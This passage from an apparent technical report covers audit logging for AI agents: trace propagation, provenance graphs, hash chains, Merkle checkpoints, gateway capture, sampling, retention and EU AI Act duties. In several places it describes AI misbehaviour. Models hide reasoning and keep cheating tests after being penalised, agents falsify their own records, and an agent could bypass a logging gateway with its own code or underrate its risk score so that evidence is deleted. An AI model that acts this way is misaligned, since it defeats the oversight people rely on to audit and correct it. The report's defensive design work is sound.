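OpenTelemetry describes two options for companies that want to record content. They can put it directly on the spans, which the project considers best suited to cases such as testing before release. Or they can store it elsewhere, with separate access controls, and put a reference on the span, which the project recommends for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. However, the April version of the conventions had yet to document a common way to record the reference, so each company had to invent the field that links a span to its content.

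As a compromise, the illustrative company could keep the recipient, customer number, payment amount and text hash as separate fields in the event, and the full text in a restricted store. Its structural rules would then work without anyone opening the text. OpenTelemetry treats a tool's arguments as a single field that is either recorded whole or left out, so the company would have to add the separate fields itself.

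### Following a request from caller to callee

Records from different agents can be linked only if each caller passes an identifier to whatever it calls. Suppose employee 114 gives the task to a planning agent, which delegates the email to a supplier's mail agent. The mail agent uses a translation skill, and the skill calls a mail service. The planning agent includes the trace identifier and its current span's identifier in its request. The mail agent opens a new span with the same trace identifier and records the planning agent's span as the parent. It then passes the trace identifier and its own span identifier to the skill, which does the same for the mail service. An investigator can later collect every span with that trace identifier and follow the parent fields from the mail service back to the employee, if the supplier kept its spans and agrees to share them.

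A chain of records is complete only if every handoff preserves the identifiers. If each of the four handoffs did so 95% of the time, independently of the others, the full chain would survive in 81% of runs, and about 370 of every 2,000 daily runs would have a broken chain. Nian and colleagues count recovered links backwards from the component that performed the action, so a break between the planning agent and the mail agent leaves only the mail service, the skill and the supplier's agent out of five participants. The two missing participants are the ones most likely to explain why the email was sent.

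Queues are a common place for a chain of records to break. An agent leaves a task in a queue, and another program picks it up later. If the message contains only the task, that program starts a new trace with no parent. If the program handles 50 tasks in one batch, its record needs a list of links, because a single parent field cannot represent all 50 sources.

Third-party tools may discard the identifiers or keep their records in a system the customer cannot search. Identifiers can also be lost within one company, such as when an employee copies the text of an agent's output into a support ticket. If 40 agents share one login for the mail service, its log shows the same account name for all of them, and the investigator has to work out from timing which agent sent the message. Giving each agent its own credentials solves this, but the company then has more credentials to manage.

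Sharif's draft requires an agent that splits its work into parallel paths to give each path a separate session, and the delegation record in the original session must refer to the new one. But the draft's list of fields for delegation records doesn't include one for that reference. Two companies could each follow the draft, choose different names for the field, and be unable to trace each other's sessions automatically.

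An unbroken chain shows who called whom, but a trace identifier doesn't prove that each caller had the right to delegate. Nian and colleagues discuss a proposal for signed tokens that state what an agent may do on a person's behalf. They point out that such tokens cover the moment of authorisation but not everything that follows, so an audit needs both the token and the trace.

The same team has tested a way to recover part of a chain after the identifiers are gone. Each agent's model slightly shifts its choice of words according to a secret key, and an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a separate test with all agent identifiers removed, the team reported agent-level attribution of 21.5% to 24.5%, against at most 4.2% for the alternatives. That is better than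 nothing but far too low to assign responsibility. The method also needs every agent's cooperation in advance, and it works only on prose, so it can identify which agent wrote an email but not which one sent a payment.

### What provenance graphs add

A trace normally gives each span one parent, which suits a sequence of calls but does not represent everything a step used. For example, a draft may depend on a customer record, a style guide and a line that another run added to the agent's memory a week earlier. Nian and colleagues observe that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer those dependencies.

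A provenance graph records them directly. Its nodes are data, actions and the people or agents responsible, and its edges have labels such as "used", "produced" and "acted on behalf of". The World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a standard vocabulary for such graphs, in 2013. In the memory example, one run produced the line and a later run used it. The runs have separate traces and neither called the other, but the graph connects them through that line.

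Investigators can also follow the graph forwards. In the consumer-credit deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, agents relied on an outdated policy document. An investigator could start from that version of the document and follow the "used" edges to every customer in whose case it was used. This works only if each document version has its own identifier and the schema records which version the agent received.

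The "used" edges record every document the agent received, whether or not it affected the output. If an agent receives 40 documents before it writes an email, the graph has 40 edges, even if only one document shaped the text. To find out which one mattered, an investigator could rerun the task, leaving out a different document each time. That is slow, and a single rerun would be weak evidence because models can give different answers to the same input.

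### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out reasoning before they act, and investigators turn to it for an explanation. The event record should have a field for this reasoning, but it is the model's own account of its behaviour and can leave out what caused an action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to follow the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The models could also answer the questions without much written reasoning, whereas a long agent task may force a model to write out more of its reasoning.

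Work at OpenAI by Baker and colleagues, also from 2025, supports that second point. On coding tasks, a model often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat the tests, and a monitor that read the reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only actions. But when the team penalised the model during training for writing such thoughts, it learned to keep them out of its reasoning and went on cheating. How much weight the reasoning deserves therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which a company that buys access to it may not know.

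In the email example, the reasoning is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. The investigator has good cause to compare drafts A and B if the reasoning recorded at R3 reads "take out the customer's name so the check passes", but should compare them even if it reads "make the tone friendlier". The investigator should not treat a statement that a manager has approved the message as evidence of approval until R4 confirms it.

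The same caution applies to numbers that an agent assigns to itself. In Sharif's payment example, the decision record has a confidence of 0.97 and a risk score of 0.12, and the draft defines the risk score as the agent's own assessment. The draft stores reasoning only as an optional hash, which can show whether someone later changed the text but not whether the text is accurate. A schema should also mark whether the stored text is the model's raw reasoning or a summary, because some providers return only a summary.

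## Protecting the record against gaps and alteration

Before relying on the five records from the email run, an auditor needs to know whether the software captured every event, whether each record was true when the software wrote it, and whether anyone changed a record later. Cryptography can help with only the last of these.

| Question | How the email record could fail | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
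| Was every event captured? | The blocked email, R2, never reached the log | Capture outside the agent, sequence numbers, comparison with other systems' logs |
| Did anyone change a record later? | An administrator deletes R2 after the complaint | Hash chains, Merkle trees, signed checkpoints held elsewhere |
| Was the record true when written? | R4 names employee 27 as the approver, but the agent approved the email itself | Records from a system that the agent does not control |

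Agents have falsified parts of their own records, and investigators of a July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents had to work from incomplete transcripts.

### From an append-only log to a hash chain

An append-only log allows new records but blocks edits and deletions. This prevents accidental changes and tampering by ordinary users, but whoever controls the storage can usually lift the restriction, change a record and then restore the restriction.

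A hash chain makes such a change detectable. The software computes a hash for each record from the record's content and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the content of record i, h_{i−1} is the previous record's hash, and ‖ joins the two. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a 32-byte code. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different input that gives the same code.

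Suppose an administrator changes the policy decision in R2 from "block" to "allow". An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a hash for R2 that differs from the stored one. The administrator can replace the stored hash, but the hash for R3 depends on the old value, so the mismatch moves to R3. To hide the change, the administrator has to recompute every hash from R2 to the end of the log.

Unfortunately, a dishonest administrator could easily rebuild the chain. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes one of several recent designs that use a chain, a system that checks agents' tool calls inside the operating system, and reports that each chained audit record takes 0.73 microseconds. At that speed, chaining or rebuilding a day's 300,000 events at the illustrative company would take about 0.2 seconds. The administrator could also delete R5 and leave a shorter chain, R1 to R4, in which every hash is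 correct.

In its basic form, the log design that Ojewale and colleagues published in January 2026 can be truncated or rewritten without detection. Their open-source library writes one record per line to a text file and computes each SHA-256 hash from the event and the previous hash, with the fixed word "GENESIS" standing in for the previous hash in the first record. A checking function replays the chain and reports how many records it checked and where it found the first mismatch. A file missing its last 100 records still passes, and the auditor has no independent count to compare with the lower total, so Ojewale and colleagues overstate the check when they write that an auditor can use it to confirm that nobody has truncated the log. Since the hash uses no secret, anyone who can write to the file can also rebuild it from "GENESIS" onwards. The wider design allows for signatures and for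 anchoring the log with an outside timestamping service, and the anchoring would deal with both problems.

The library records the registration of datasets, fine-tuning, evaluation, deployment and the approvals for each, but not the individual tool calls in an agent's run. Ojewale and colleagues describe its overhead as modest but publish no measurements. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a control layer that keeps append-only, hash-chained logs of every tool call.

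### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

A Merkle tree makes it much quicker to check a single record. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. For four records the calculation is:

root = H( H( H(r_1) ‖ H(r_2) ) ‖ H( H(r_3) ‖ H(r_4) ) )

To prove that R2 is in the log, the company gives the auditor R2, the hash of R1 and the combined hash of R3 and R4. The auditor hashes R2, joins the result to the hash of R1 and hashes again, then joins that result to the combined hash and hashes once more. If the final result equals the root, R2 was in the log when the software computed the root.

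This proof needs two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the log adds one. A log of 524,288 records would need 19, so a proof for one of the company's 300,000 daily events needs at most 19 hashes, or 608 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took only 3 KB. With a plain chain, an auditor checking an event from the middle of the day would need the roughly 150,000 records after it, or about 750 megabytes at the five kilobytes per record assumed earlier. Those records would also contain other customers' data, whereas a Merkle proof contains only hashes.

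All this assumes that the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the root. The company can provide one in a signed checkpoint, which contains the root, the number of records, the time and a digital signature. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The company sends the checkpoint to a party outside its control, such as its auditor or a timestamping service. An administrator who later deletes R2 can rebuild the tree and sign a new root but cannot change the auditor's copy. The number of records also makes it possible to detect if events are removed from the end of the log.

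Events since the last checkpoint remain unprotected. If the illustrative company sends a checkpoint every hour and its agents work around the clock, someone could rewrite up to about 12,500 events before the next one. A checkpoint every five minutes would reduce this to about 1,000.

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, one with R2 and one without, and send checkpoints from each to different people. Both logs would pass every check. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the designers of Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, recognised this risk but left the exchange of checkpoints between users to future work. *NovaFabric* adopts a later solution for agent logs, in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. To pass off both logs as genuine, the operator would then have to get enough witnesses to sign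 conflicting checkpoints.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of an agent's records from 0 to 3. The right-hand column below adds what someone with full access to the system could still do at each grade.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: none | No means of verification | Change any record unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries through the log | Bypass the log and edit the underlying storage |
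| 2: hash-chained | A change to one entry invalidates the links after it | Rebuild the chain after the change |
| 3: signed | Third parties can check signatures on entries or batches | Rebuild the chain and sign it again with the same key |

The scale has no separate level for a checkpoint held outside the company, although such a checkpoint limits what an insider with the signing key can do. In Zhao and colleagues' worked case, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, which would put it at level 3, but no outside party holds a checkpoint. They list an outside checkpoint among the improvements the firm should make.

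Nian and colleagues point out that signing old records protects them only from the time of signing, because someone may have altered them before then. Protection therefore has to start when the software records the event. Of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

Some descriptions of these methods overstate what they can prove. *Mandato* (2026), which combines a hash chain with timestamped Merkle roots, claims that an auditor can use them to verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. But they show completeness only in the narrow sense that the log still contains everything it contained at the checkpoint, and some actions may never have been logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal of a very similar design.

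If a harness leaves out the blocked email or adds an approval that nobody gave, it computes the hashes from the faulty log, so the chain still passes every check. Zhao and colleagues therefore want auditors to test completeness against a record that the agent does not write.

### Capture outside the agent's reach

Records can also be wrong without deliberate falsification. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by the harnesses of coding agents and found 33 that would mislead a reader. In 27 of these, the harness for SWE-agent had dropped a total of 55 tool calls. The harness also stored its own message about a timeout as if the model had written it. A hash chain would not have detected these errors, because they were already in the records when the harness wrote them.

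The company can reduce both kinds of failure by recording actions at a point that the agent has to pass through but cannot alter. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway between the agents and all their tool servers, which logs every call with the policy decision and the trace identifier. For this to work, the gateway has to be the only way to reach the tools. For example, only the gateway can hold the password for the mail service, because an agent with its own copy could send an email without the gateway logging it.

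If an agent can run code, its audit trail also needs a record from the host, the machine the agent runs on. The host's operating system can log each program that starts, each file that changes and each network connection, even when the agent does not use an approved tool. These logs tell an auditor less, since a record of a connection to a mail server does not identify the recipient or the approver. They are useful mainly as evidence that something happened outside the gateway. The agent must not have administrator rights on the host, or it could turn this log off too.

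Aegis shows that checking and recording each tool call need not slow an agent down much. A component inside the agent's software intercepts each call and sends it to a separate gateway, which allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The gateway then signs the record and adds it to a hash chain. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, with delays longer than 23.1 milliseconds for 1% of calls. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice. If a run in the illustration contains 20 tool calls, Aegis would add about 0.17 seconds to it.

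The test ran on a local deployment, so a gateway in another data centre would add network delay. The timing covers extracting the arguments, the round trip to the gateway, the classification and the policy check, but Yuan and colleagues do not say whether it includes signing and storing the record. The timing excludes the wait for a person, which can last up to five minutes when Aegis holds a call.

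Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack, so a company whose agents mostly query databases could see a much higher rate. Even at 1.2%, the 2,000 daily runs, at 20 calls each, would produce about 480 false alarms a day. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the same evaluation, but the team chose them from known types and acknowledges that the rules may miss new ones.

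A more serious limit for the audit trail is that Aegis intercepts only calls that pass through the software it has modified. An agent that writes and runs its own program to contact the mail service could escape both the check and the record. Yuan and colleagues exclude such direct calls from their threat model. A gateway that controls the credentials would close this route.

### Finding the events that are missing

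Sequence numbers are the simplest way to expose a gap. Suppose the gateway numbers the email run's records 1 to 5 as it captures them. If the log later contains only 1, 3, 4 and 5, the auditor knows that record 2 is missing, even though its content may be lost. *HANSARD* (2026) applies this idea with separate recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes and delegation, each of which numbers its own entries and keeps its signing key in protected hardware. The gateway or recorder has to assign the numbers, because an agent that numbered its own records could skip an action and continue with the next number. *HANSARD* also states that the numbers do not expose actions that bypass the recorders.

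An auditor cannot tell from sequence numbers that the last record is missing, because there is no later number to create a gap. To help with this, the gateway writes a start marker with the run identifier when a run begins and an end marker with the number of events when it ends. If the end marker is missing, the run is still going, it crashed, or someone removed the end of the record. The same method works for a phase within a run. If the log has start and end markers for an approval request but no approval between them, nobody approved the request through that system. If there are no markers, the auditor cannot tell whether there was no request or the recorder was down. A regular entry from the recorder, such as one a minute, would help to distinguish a quiet period from a failure.

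The strongest test compares the agent's log with the log of the system that received the action. Zhao and colleagues recommend doing this in both directions. For emails, the company first checks that each delivery in the mail gateway's log has a matching event in the agent's log. If one doesn't, the agent's log missed an action. The company then checks that each delivery recorded in the agent's log also appears in the gateway's log. If one doesn't, the agent may have recorded a failed attempt as a success or invented the event.

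The company has to match individual emails, preferably by an identifier that both systems record, or else by recipient, text hash and time. Comparing totals is not enough, because if the agent's log omits one email and contains one that never existed, both systems can still have 400 entries for the day. Zhao and colleagues also advise the firm in their case to have the mail gateway record which client sent each message. Without that field, the company can't tell whether an unmatched email came from an agent or from an employee using the same account.

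No one has to read the logs to make this comparison, so the illustrative company could run it nightly on every external email and send its reviewers only the mismatches. It works equally well for payments and database changes, where the bank or database keeps its own log. It does not work for actions that leave no second record, such as reading a local file, and it is weaker when the same administrator controls both logs and could alter them together.

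A match is some evidence that a record was true when written, because two separate systems recorded the same delivery. It is not evidence for fields that only one system recorded. For example, the mail gateway can confirm that draft B reached the partner, but not that employee 27 approved it.

### Recovering responsibility after logs are lost

Sometimes the only surviving evidence is the text that a group of agents produced. Implicit execution tracing, described earlier, is meant for this situation. It uses a secret key to shift each agent's choice of words. An auditor with all the keys scores a moving window of text against each agent, looks for points where the best match changes, and assigns each passage between those points to one agent.

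Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, compared the secret-key method with methods that use no hidden signal. Two language models, given only the text, assigned 19% to 32% of tokens to the correct agent, not much better than guessing. But a statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent reached 73% to 77%, against 82% to 87% for the secret keys. The keys improved on the best ordinary method by roughly ten percentage points or less.

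A second experiment, using different conversations, tested the harder task of identifying which agent caused a failure. With agent names intact, three ways of analysing the conversations identified the responsible agent in 33% to 54% of cases. This is the proper baseline for the keyed signals, which achieved 21.5% to 24.5% after the researchers removed the names. Finding the exact step that went wrong succeeded in only 4% to 15% of cases. Lost identifiers are only part of the difficulty, since even with names intact the best method was wrong almost half the time.

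The method also requires changing the model's token probabilities during writing, which a company may be unable to do with a model it rents from another provider. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, so the results may not apply to an email an employee has thoroughly edited. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could remove the signal or forge another agent's.

A second copy under a different administrator is much better protection for logs that a company controls. Storing another 1.5 gigabytes a day would cost the illustrative company little, and the copy would preserve the approvals and tool calls that nobody can reconstruct from the wording of an email. Tracing by word choice is more useful when the text has passed through several companies and the investigator cannot obtain their logs.

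## Deciding what to keep, for how long, and what the law requires

Retention sampling, or choosing which records to store in full, developed in large web services, where one request passes through many machines and each records its part of the trace. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of about a billion traces a day at Facebook, with several megabytes of data per traced request. Services of that size usually record or store only a small share of their traces. The illustrative company produces far less data and needs it for a different purpose, so it should copy these methods only in part.

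### Sampling at the start or the end of a trace

In head sampling, the tracing software decides whether to keep a trace when the request arrives. It passes a flag along with the trace identifier, and each later service records its work only if the flag is on. Skipped requests add almost no overhead. Jaeger, an open-source tracing tool, keeps 0.1% of traces by default, and Zhang and colleagues report rates as low as 0.001% in some production systems. The drawback is that the software has to decide before the request runs.

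In tail sampling, every service records everything and sends it to a collector. The collector groups the spans by trace, waits, and then applies rules such as "keep every trace that contains an error". It has to hold every trace in memory until it makes a decision. Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling* lists defaults of a 30-second wait from the first span and 50,000 traces in memory. All the spans of a trace must also reach the same collector, according to pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026). Zhang and colleagues calculate that tail sampling needs 100 times the collector capacity of a 1% head sample. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, reports cutting the memory by up to 65%, partly by moving waiting traces to disk, but this uses more processor time.

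A 30-second wait is too short for most agents. The email run lasted seven minutes and 20 seconds. A collector with the default setting would have decided at 10:02:41, when it had received the customer lookup and the blocked email but not the rewrite, the approval or the delivery. The illustrative company could wait longer, since a day of its events would fit in an ordinary laptop's memory. It should still write the records to disk first, because a crash would erase anything the collector held only in memory.

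Waiting longer does not help if no rule covers the problem. The email caused no error or unusual delay, so a typical tail sampler would have discarded its trace. Hindsight, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, has the same limit. Each machine keeps its trace data in local memory and sends it to the collector only when software detects a symptom, much as a dashboard camera saves its footage after a jolt. New data eventually overwrites the old, and the team considers a window of tens of seconds reasonable. That is long enough to catch a slow database, but in the email case the first symptom was a complaint the next day, when the data would already have been overwritten.

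### What a 1% sample does to an audit trail

A 1% head sample is adequate for measuring speed. It would keep 20 of the company's 2,000 daily runs, or 600 in 30 days. If runs last five minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes, those 600 runs give the monthly average to within about 24 seconds at 95% confidence. Totals are also easy to estimate by multiplying the sample's total by the reciprocal of the sampling rate, here 100, as *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) explains.

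An auditor cannot work out from a 1% sample of runs what happened with a particular email. If someone complains about that email, there is a 99% chance that the company has no record of the run in question. The sample is also likely to miss patterns across runs. In the earlier example, 20 runs each sent part of a customer file to the same address. The chance that the sample includes even two of them is 1.7%.

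Sampling also disables the checks for missing records. If agents send 400 emails in a day and the audit log covers 1% of runs, a comparison with the mail gateway's log will find about 396 deliveries without a matching event. The company cannot tell which of those emails bypassed the recorder and which the sampler skipped.

Srikumar and Nguyen nevertheless use as their model network security, where companies log perhaps one packet in 1,000. At that rate, the company would keep records of two runs a day. Their broader advice to monitor agents more heavily where the stakes are higher is sound. But a sample that is good enough for estimating traffic may not include the record needed to investigate a particular payment.

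Monitoring guides advise against sampling in a case like this. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second, whereas the company starts one run every 43 seconds. The guide also warns against sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data, unless the company can send the unsampled data to cheap storage. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends not sampling language-model and agent calls at all.

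### A short record of everything, full content for some runs

The alternative is to keep a short record of every event for the whole retention period, but keep the full content (prompts, retrieved documents, tool results, messages and recorded reasoning) only for selected runs. Investigators can then use the short records to establish that an action took place and who requested it, even if the company has deleted the full content.

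A company can't know on the day of a run whether it will lead to a complaint, so it should keep all content for a while and thin it later. For example, it could keep everything for 30 days, then delete the content of runs that no rule protects. This amounts to tail sampling with a 30-day wait. The company should also keep the content of a random share of ordinary runs. Otherwise, any content older than 30 days will come only from runs protected by a rule.

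The table gives the storage for the illustrative fleet over six months (183 days). The last column includes the short records and assumes that rules and random choice together protect 10% of runs.

| What the company stores | Per day | Six months, everything | Six months, thinned after 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short record of every event, 0.5 KB each | 0.15 GB | 27 GB | not thinned |
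| Every event with its content, 4 KB each | 1.2 GB | 220 GB | 82 GB |
| Full input of every model call, 2.55 million tokens a run | 20.4 GB | 3.7 TB | 0.95 TB |

The event sizes are assumptions. Sharif estimates 500 to 800 bytes for a record with only his draft's required fields and up to 2,000 with the optional ones, so half a kilobyte is a low estimate for a schema that also holds recipients and approvals. At 2 KB each, the short records would take up about 110 GB. Compression would reduce all of these figures by a factor of five to ten, based on Sharif's estimate for this kind of data.

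The last row shows how transcripts affect storage. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness usually resends the whole conversation each time. If a run has 50 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final conversation is 100,000 tokens long. But a harness that logs the full input of each call stores 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 100,000, for a total of 2.55 million. At four bytes a token, that is about 10 MB a run. The harness could instead store each passage once and let later calls refer to it, which would reduce six months of transcripts to about 146 GB. This saves much less when the agent reads millions of tokens of new documents or code.

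Storing even 3.7 TB costs only about $75 a month at an assumed two US cents per gigabyte, although making that much text searchable would cost more. For a company of this size, the main reason to keep less of the content is that it is full of personal data. Cost becomes a serious reason at a thousand times the volume.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. These figures are a cloud vendor's general advice, and a company still has to decide which category each record belongs in. A tool result that an engineer regards as debugging data may be the only evidence of what the agent read.

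### Content that no schedule should delete early

Four kinds of event justify keeping the content for as long as the short record:

| Event | Content to keep |
| --- | --- |
| Irreversible action | The exact message, payment or command, and what the agent had read by then |
| Approval | What the approver saw, and the answer |
| Refusal | The blocked request and any later attempts |
| Policy exception | Who granted it, why, for which actions and until when |

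When any event in a run qualifies, these rules should protect the whole run. In the email case, the block, the approval and the delivery would each qualify, but the agent's rewrite of the draft between them would not. A rule applied event by event would therefore delete the reasoning the agent logged as it changed the draft.

Policy waivers are easy to lose because people often grant them outside the agent's run. The trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would therefore include each waiver's reasons and scope. If the company waives rule M4 for a week to clear a backlog, that week's unapproved emails look like breaches to an auditor who cannot find the waiver.

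The rules should also use fields that the agent does not control. If an agent's own risk score determined which content was kept, an agent that underrated its risk would cause evidence to be deleted sooner. The gateway should set the fields for reversibility and policy decisions. If nearly every run sends an external email, the first rule will cover nearly every run. The company could then limit the rule to emails that draw on customer records, or accept the extra storage.

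### Stopping deletion when something may have gone wrong

A deletion schedule can destroy evidence just as an investigation starts. If logs are deleted after 30 days and the recipient complains on day 29, the company has one day to find the run. The company needs a way to place a hold, which is an instruction that suspends deletion for a defined set of records. The deletion software has to check for holds immediately before it removes anything.

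Suspicion alone should be enough to start a hold. A complaint, a security alert or an unexplained mismatch with the gateway's log would all qualify, since an unnecessary hold does little harm and lost content can't be recovered. The hold should cover more than the suspect run, for example every run by the same agent version that week and every run that used the same document or wrote to the same recipient. It should also cover host logs and suppliers' records, which may be deleted sooner. The company should log who ordered the hold and why, set a date for reviewing it, and give the power to release it to someone outside the team under investigation.

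A hold preserves content only if someone suspects a problem before the content expires. In the mortgage example from Ojewale and colleagues, the customer learned only later, from the bank's underwriters, that the recommended product was unsuitable. If that takes more than 30 days, a 30-day schedule will have deleted the conversation. The company should set the period for each kind of agent by how long harm usually takes to come to light. Thirty days may be enough for misdirected emails but could easily be too short for credit or medical advice.

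### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI in products already subject to the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The example company's mail agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that decides who gets a loan would fall under Annex III.

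The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or have it developed and then market it or put it into service under their own name, from deployers, which use it. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is likely to be both. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the amended Act, gives the duties as follows:

| Provision | Applies to | Duty |
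| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| Article 21(2) | Provider | Give authorities access to those logs after a reasoned request |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control, for the same minimum period |
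| Article 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation, but not logs, for ten years |

Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can override the six-month minimum. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law requires.

Article 12 gives little detail on what to log. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists three purposes for the events a system must be able to record: identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must cover the period of each use, the reference database, the matching input and the people who verified the result. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* likewise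 notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

The Act does not explicitly require full transcripts or ban sampling, but logging only a random 1% of runs is hard to reconcile with the duty to enable the recording of events that reveal risk. Deleting part of the content after 30 days is also legally uncertain, because Articles 19 and 26 do not settle whether text stored separately counts as part of the "logs". For a high-risk agent, keeping the full content for six months is safer unless data-protection law requires earlier deletion.

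### The new dates

These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports.

Many older guides, including Sharif's draft, still give August 2026, which was the date for Annex III systems before the amendment. That date was correct when Sharif submitted the draft in March, but the draft also contains errors that the amendment did not cause. It attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, and it cites Article 12(2) as requiring logs to conform to recognised standards, a requirement that is not in the text.

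If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act applies only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Companies often replace the models behind their agents, but the amended article does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

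### Standards and sector rules

No finished technical standard yet specifies the details that Article 12 leaves open. The European Parliament and Council cite the delay in preparing standards as one reason for the amendment. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. Sharif's draft and OpenTelemetry's conventions are also unfinished. A company designing a log now should therefore expect to rename fields later, which is easier than recovering data it never recorded.

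Some sector rules set firm retention periods, although not specifically for AI. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, which applies through contracts rather than legislation, requires companies to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others, so a company that kept a payment agent's logs for only six months could fall short of the standard. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications, and the recorded information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. For a credit agent, that could include retrieved documents and tool results that an engineer would otherwise have deleted within two weeks.

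### Personal data in the trail

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions that include data a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The AI Act's minimum retention period is in turn subject to data-protection law, so neither law specifies exactly how much of a customer's file may stay in a log. Storing text separately from the record of the agent's actions reduces this conflict, because the company can delete the text and keep the record.

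Redaction is difficult because it can remove evidence an auditor needs. AWS advises removing personal information before a log reaches storage, because every later reader of an unredacted log creates a data-protection problem. This is clearly right for passwords and access keys, since an auditor needs to know which credential the agent used but never the secret itself. In the email case, however, if a filter deletes the customer's name from draft B, nobody can use the log to determine whether the email disclosed it.

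A better filter replaces each name with a consistent label, such as "customer P-317", and keeps the key to the labels in a restricted store. The auditor can then see that the email named the same customer whose record the agent had read. Filters also miss some descriptions that identify a person without naming them, such as "the only dentist in the village", so the company should still treat redacted text as personal data.

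Employees need protection as well. Sharif recommends recording a person who overrides an agent under a pseudonym or role. The company can still identify the person behind a pseudonym if it keeps the key, but a role such as "duty manager" may fit six people, in which case the record doesn't show which of them gave the approval.

Srikumar and Nguyen want rules on access and retention built into the log format from the start. At the illustrative company, engineers could see the short records, the four reviewers could open the content of runs assigned to them, and investigators could open other runs by entering a case number. The system should log every access, because anyone who browses transcripts out of curiosity is misusing customer data.

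Erasure can conflict with the hash chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted record with a tombstone, which keeps the original's identifier and time. It also stores the original's hash so that a checker can accept the break in the chain. However, the draft resets the outcome to "success" and keeps only the original type of action. If the company erased R2 this way, the evidence that a policy check had blocked the email would disappear with the customer's data. An administrator could misuse the same procedure to hide an embarrassing record. Tombstones should therefore keep the outcome and the policy decision, and name the person who authorised the deletion. If the chain covers only short records under pseudonyms, the company can delete content without breaking the chain and will rarely need a tombstone.

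### What a stored hash can prove

If the company has deleted draft B after 30 days, it can still use the hash in R5 to check whether the recipient's copy is identical to the text the agent sent. If the recipient's mail software has changed even one character, the hashes differ, and the company cannot tell a harmless change from a forged paragraph. The company also cannot use the hash to work out whether the email disclosed anything.

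A hash can also reveal the data it replaced. If a log contains the SHA-256 hash of a four-digit customer number instead of the number itself, anyone with the log can hash all 10,000 possible numbers in well under a second and find the match. The same attack works on telephone numbers, dates of birth and standard letters in which only the name varies. Sharif's draft acknowledges that records may contain personal data "even in hashed form", but it specifies plain SHA-256, which does not protect short inputs from guessing.

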